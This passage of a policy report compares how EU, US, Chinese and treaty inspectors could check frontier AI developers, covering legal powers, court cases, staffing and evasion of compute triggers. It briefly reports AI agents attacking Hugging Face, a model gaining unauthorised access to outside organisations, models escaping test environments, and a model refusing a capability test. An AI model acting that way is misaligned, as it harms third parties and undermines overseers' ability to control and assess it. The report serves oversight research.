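| What officials can obtain | Documents, written answers and access to the model | Documents, data, access to the product and spoken answers from staff |
| Warning | A written request with a deadline | None required for the company |
| Entry to premises | Not provided for | Yes, within the EU |
| Financial pressure | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Similar fines, plus daily penalties |

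The daily penalties can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, refusing an inspection could cost up to €5 million a day, or €150 million in 30 days. That penalty might not deter a developer hiding something that would stop a profitable release, but the officials could also return with the police.

The Commission has long made such visits in competition cases, searching companies for evidence of price-fixing. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million for breaking a seal that inspectors had put on a door to secure it overnight. A seal would do little to protect files that staff can delete from home, but the Omnibus also lets the AI Office order a company to keep all data the office may need as evidence.

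### Why the EU can't use these visits to check a model's safety

The Omnibus's powers to enter premises apply to products but don't extend to the AI Act's rules for models. Those rules cover most of what matters in this field, such as whether a developer has assessed a model's dangerous abilities and protected its weights. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explain that lawmakers wanted the AI Office to have the same role for products as a national market surveillance authority.

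Many of the product rules don't apply yet either. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those for selecting job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. In December 2026, officials could therefore visit a developer's Dublin office to check whether its chatbot broke a ban on sexual deepfakes, but not whether an AI agent could copy the model weights.

Officials might still discover something about a model while inspecting a product. The Omnibus lets them use the information they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. Because the Act also contains the rules on models, they could arguably use the information to enforce those rules. But their questions to staff must relate to the stated subject of the visit, so a company would have good grounds to object if officials said they were checking a chatbot's labels and then asked mostly about training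 runs.

Geography is another obstacle, because officials may enter premises only within the EU and the leading American developers do most of their work in California. Officials might be able to use a computer in Europe to read records held in California. A similar question arose in 2024, when the Commission raided Dutch and Polish subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded emails stored in China. The subsidiaries argued that they couldn't be made to hand the emails over, but the president of the EU's General Court declined to suspend the demand. That decision was provisional, and it would not let officials question an engineer in San Francisco.

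Lawmakers could close the first gap by extending the visiting powers to model makers. The location problem is harder to solve, but the EU could require companies to allow inspections elsewhere as a condition of access to its market. The FDA already has similar leverage over Indian drug factories.

### The first information requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to makers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duty to control large-scale risks. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, whose reports could help it decide what to ask for next.

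In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, says the requests concerned two incidents that summer: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

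Written requests give a company time to prepare its answers with its lawyers. They can still be useful before an inspection, because inspectors can later compare those answers with the logs.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question for models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. But it also requires makers of the most capable models to reduce risks that may stem from their development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. If everything before release is exempt, a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before the EU had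 any right to ask about it.

The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher figure, with more than 40 in the safety unit out of over 140 in the whole office. A unit of that size could check six developers for two days each quarter, but a permanent team of six at each developer would take all 36 of the evaluation unit's staff.

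### Hungary's proposal

In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Its members would join AI companies' work during development and testing, and could slow or stop work on a model they judged too risky, according to Bede (2026). Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, defended the idea before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. He argued that companies' voluntary commitments weren't enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives.

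The proposed team would have a public mandate and the power to intervene, which the evaluators now working in AI companies lack. Its members would be more like resident inspectors than inspectors who arrive unannounced, and companies would take their questions much more seriously because the team could stop a model.

Hungary's proposal would need new legislation, since the Commission's existing power to restrict sales does not cover stopping research. The experts would also have to work where the models are developed, which is often outside the EU. An American developer might prefer to delay its European release rather than let EU officials decide which models it may train. The proposal therefore seems more realistic as a condition of access to the European market, or as part of an agreement with the United States, than as an order to let the experts work in California.

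Even experts with full access would need something to measure a developer against. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, the company counted the refusal as a success at the task, cautiously assuming that the model could have done it. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the stages at which developers make such judgements and require them to explain their choices. Inspectors could use the list to prepare questions without scripting the whole interview.

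### The United States has reports and audits but no inspectors

No American federal law requires frontier developers to admit safety inspectors. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements, much as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Developers can withhold models from voluntary testers. Anthropic, for instance, did not give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes. CAISI also had no head in November 2026 and was moving closer to the White House, according to Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026).

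California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are useful because few American laws give officials any information about internal use. But the developer writes them, and the law creates no inspectors to check them against the company's logs.

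The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements about these risks. The law also protects certain employees who report a serious danger. The state may depend on these employees, because it is hard to prove a statement false without evidence from inside the company.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for an annual audit, which lets an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but the timing is predictable. As in the Gujarat experiment, someone other than the developer could choose and pay the auditor, and a second team could recheck part of the work unannounced. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also called for yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

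### Would American inspectors need a warrant?

If Congress or a state created an AI inspectorate, its inspectors would also have to comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. Three of the Court's decisions show how a surprise inspection could work.

In 1975 a workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. He told the owner that nobody had complained and that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled in the owner's favor in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978).

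Surprise inspections were still possible. The court said that the agency could get a warrant without suspecting a particular firm if it showed that it had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria. It could also get the warrant without telling the firm. An AI inspectorate that chose its visits by lottery would therefore have a legal advantage as well as a practical one, because it could easily show a judge that it hadn't singled out any firm.

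Inspectors don't always need a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the court upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, where officers had found stolen cars. It allows warrantless inspections of "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect officials to look around, on three conditions:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work.
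- The law must tell owners that inspections will happen and limit their time, place and scope, so that it does part of a warrant's job.

Surprise inspections of a frontier developer might meet these conditions if Congress wrote a careful law. The government has a substantial interest in preventing AI agents from attacking other companies, and surprise may be necessary because engineers can change an agent's permissions in minutes. But the developer could argue that AI isn't a closely regulated industry in the first place.

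*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) supports that argument. The city required hotels to show the police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment. It also said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. If hotels, which cities have regulated for centuries, don't belong on that list, a court could easily exclude AI developers, who until recently had hardly any rules of their own.

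The court distinguished hotels from industries that pose a clear and significant risk to the public, and a government could reasonably argue that frontier AI is one of those industries. But an inspectorate shouldn't depend on winning that argument. Obtaining warrants in advance is safer, and adds little burden if the inspectors need only a few dozen a year.

*Patel* also suggests how to handle a company that challenges a demand for records. The court said that officers who suspect a hotel owner of tampering could guard the register until a hearing. The equivalent at an AI company would be to freeze the relevant logs and store a copy with an independent custodian while a judge decides whether inspectors may read them. The company would still get a hearing but couldn't alter the evidence beforehand.

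Even with a warrant, inspectors can't follow every lead they find, because the warrant must say where they may go and what they may examine. If they came to check monitoring and found signs of a secret training run, they might need a second warrant, and would want a judge available that day. A search warrant also doesn't oblige employees to answer questions. An agency can order people to testify, but that gives them time to prepare, and they may refuse to give answers that could incriminate them. Unscripted questioning would therefore depend largely on staff who were willing to talk and felt safe doing so.

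Congress could reduce these problems by requiring a licence to train the most capable models and making inspections a condition of that licence, as it does for nuclear plants. Courts might still reject a condition that gave inspectors unlimited access. But a company that had accepted clear inspection terms in its licence would find it much harder to argue that an inspection was unreasonable.

### China can inspect, but looks for different things

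Chinese rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to cooperate with official inspections. Companies must explain the source, size and types of their training data, how people labelled it, and how their algorithms work. They must also give inspectors the necessary technical help and data.

The police have separate powers over network security. Under rules that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018, officers in teams of at least two may enter an internet company's offices and server rooms, question the people in charge, copy records and check whether security measures work. They must show identification and an official inspection notice, but the rules don't require them to send the notice beforehand. They do have to notify a company before testing its systems remotely for weaknesses.

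In China, companies that offer the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had visited a company in Hangzhou and worked from its conference room. An employee said the company failed the first time without a clear explanation, then spent months adjusting its model before passing.

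A 2024 technical standard shows what companies have to prepare for. They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000 of these, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

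Officials can also ask their own questions, but a company that doesn't know why it failed may make its model avoid whole subjects.

These tests focus heavily on political content and other things a chatbot might say to the public. A model could pass them and still be dangerous as an agent with access to the company's servers. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they largely don't cover internal deployment. The police could still inspect the company's network security, but that is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. Chinese authorities seem to have more practical power to enter an AI company than their European or American counterparts, but no published rule directs them to use it for the checks described here.

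### Inspections under an AI treaty

A government's inspectors can't reassure another country that suspects that government of helping a company cheat. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI training, each would want evidence from inside the other country. Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider ten ways to verify such an agreement, including separate on-site inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.

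A country can refuse all three kinds of inspection. It has much less control over five of the other methods: satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The remaining two use chips that report their own location or activity. Wasil, Reed and colleagues want to combine the methods because each has gaps. For example, a satellite can show that a building uses a great deal of electricity, but somebody has to go inside or examine the chips to learn what the chips are doing.

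Older treaties organise inspections in two main ways. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the two countries inspected each other. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an international organisation carries out the inspections.

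In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party about 95% of the time. Treaties with more than two members used inspectors from an international institution about 47% of the time, roughly ten times the bilateral rate. These institutions were also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras that run constantly.

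They conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate. Hundreds of countries and companies can't easily arrange to inspect one another, and it is harder for a government to dismiss a neutral inspector as an enemy. But the percentages only cover what countries agreed to, so they don't measure which inspectors caught more cheating. An agreement between only the United States and China could still start with mutual inspections, like those at Votkinsk.

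The proposed inspectorate would rely mainly on data about electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing use, along with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when a member asked or something looked unusual.

### Letting the data order the inspection

No country has ever demanded a chemical weapons challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector. To avoid this problem, they propose that certain anomalies in computing should trigger an inspection automatically. One example would be a data centre that had declared light commercial use but started drawing as much power as a large training run. No one would have to make an accusation or reveal what a spy had seen.

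The trigger would cause false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspectorate monitors 500 large data centres, one of which is secretly training a banned model. Each month, the trigger has an 80% chance of flagging that site and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Inspectors would then make, on average, about five visits a month to compliant sites and 0.8 to the violating one, so only about one visit in seven would find a violation.

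It isn't necessarily bad if most visits find nothing, because receiving one is then hardly an insult and an honest country can accept it more easily. Inspectors could manage six short visits a month. A trigger that produced 200 a month would be useless, because either the inspectors would be overwhelmed or officials would decide which alarms to ignore, and political pressure would return.

A country that knows the exact threshold for an automatic trigger can also evade it by splitting a training run among several sites and keeping each just below the threshold. The inspectorate could keep some thresholds secret, or add random visits to sites that have triggered nothing. But members would want to know the rules before accepting them, as banks do with stress tests. Members could agree on which kinds of data count and let the inspectorate set the exact thresholds within a published range.

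An automatic trigger also cannot guarantee that inspectors will be let in. North Korea refused nuclear inspectors even though they had strong evidence. An automatic trigger would remove the excuse that a rival had invented the accusation, but the treaty would still need a penalty for refusal, perhaps a ban on buying advanced chips.

### Objections to treaty inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from older weapons in ways that make inspections harder. Inspectors can test a sample for the nerve agent sarin, but the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. Inspectors may also have to judge how dangerous a model's abilities are, and honest experts can disagree about this.

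A treaty could avoid some of these disputes by limiting things that inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used in a single training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would check fingerprints from a random sample of chips against that record. They could then confirm that the chips had done the declared training without deciding whether the model was dangerous. But a limit on computing power can miss a model that becomes dangerous with little of it, so inspectors would still need to test some models and judge whether they are dangerous.

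The technology also changes quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection methods to need continuous revision because AI abilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspectors can still use procedures from 1997. The chemical weapons treaty has a simplified way to update its technical lists, but even that can be slow. Members added the Novichok nerve agents in November 2019, 20 months after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, and the change took effect in June 2020. An AI inspectorate would need authority to revise its methods within weeks, with members able to overrule it afterwards.

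A country could also move banned work to an undeclared site. The largest sites are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes, and satellite images, electricity records or chip sales records could reveal it. Smaller sites are a greater worry, especially as training becomes more efficient. If the power needed for the same result fell by two thirds each year, a training run that once required 150 megawatts would need about 17 two years later, which an ordinary data centre could supply. The inspectorate would have to lower its thresholds over time and visit more sites, or rely more on chips that report their own use and on people who know about the work.

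The most serious objection is probably that rivals might use inspections to spy. Stolen model weights would be far more valuable than a photograph of a missile factory, and a thief can copy them in full. Mutual access doesn't fully solve the problem, since the country in the lead has more to lose. A neutral inspectorate would help, though the eavesdropping scandal in Iraq shows that intelligence services can exploit one. The inspectors could therefore use equipment that both sides had examined and take away only an agreed answer, such as whether two fingerprints match. This restriction would mean that inspections revealed very little, but it would also prevent inspectors from following up unexpected discoveries. Interviews would restore some of that freedom but would put secrets at greater risk.

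The inspectorate would also have to recruit people who can do all this. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000–3 million. Even the best-paid inspector would earn only about a quarter as much as the lowest-paid of these engineers. The chemical weapons organisation also limits most staff to seven years, which makes the shortage worse.

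Paying 50 specialists $1 million a year each would cost $50 million annually, far less than a large training cluster. The greater difficulty may be persuading governments to pay an inspector several times as much as the official in charge. They could limit market rates to the few inspectors who need to understand the newest models.
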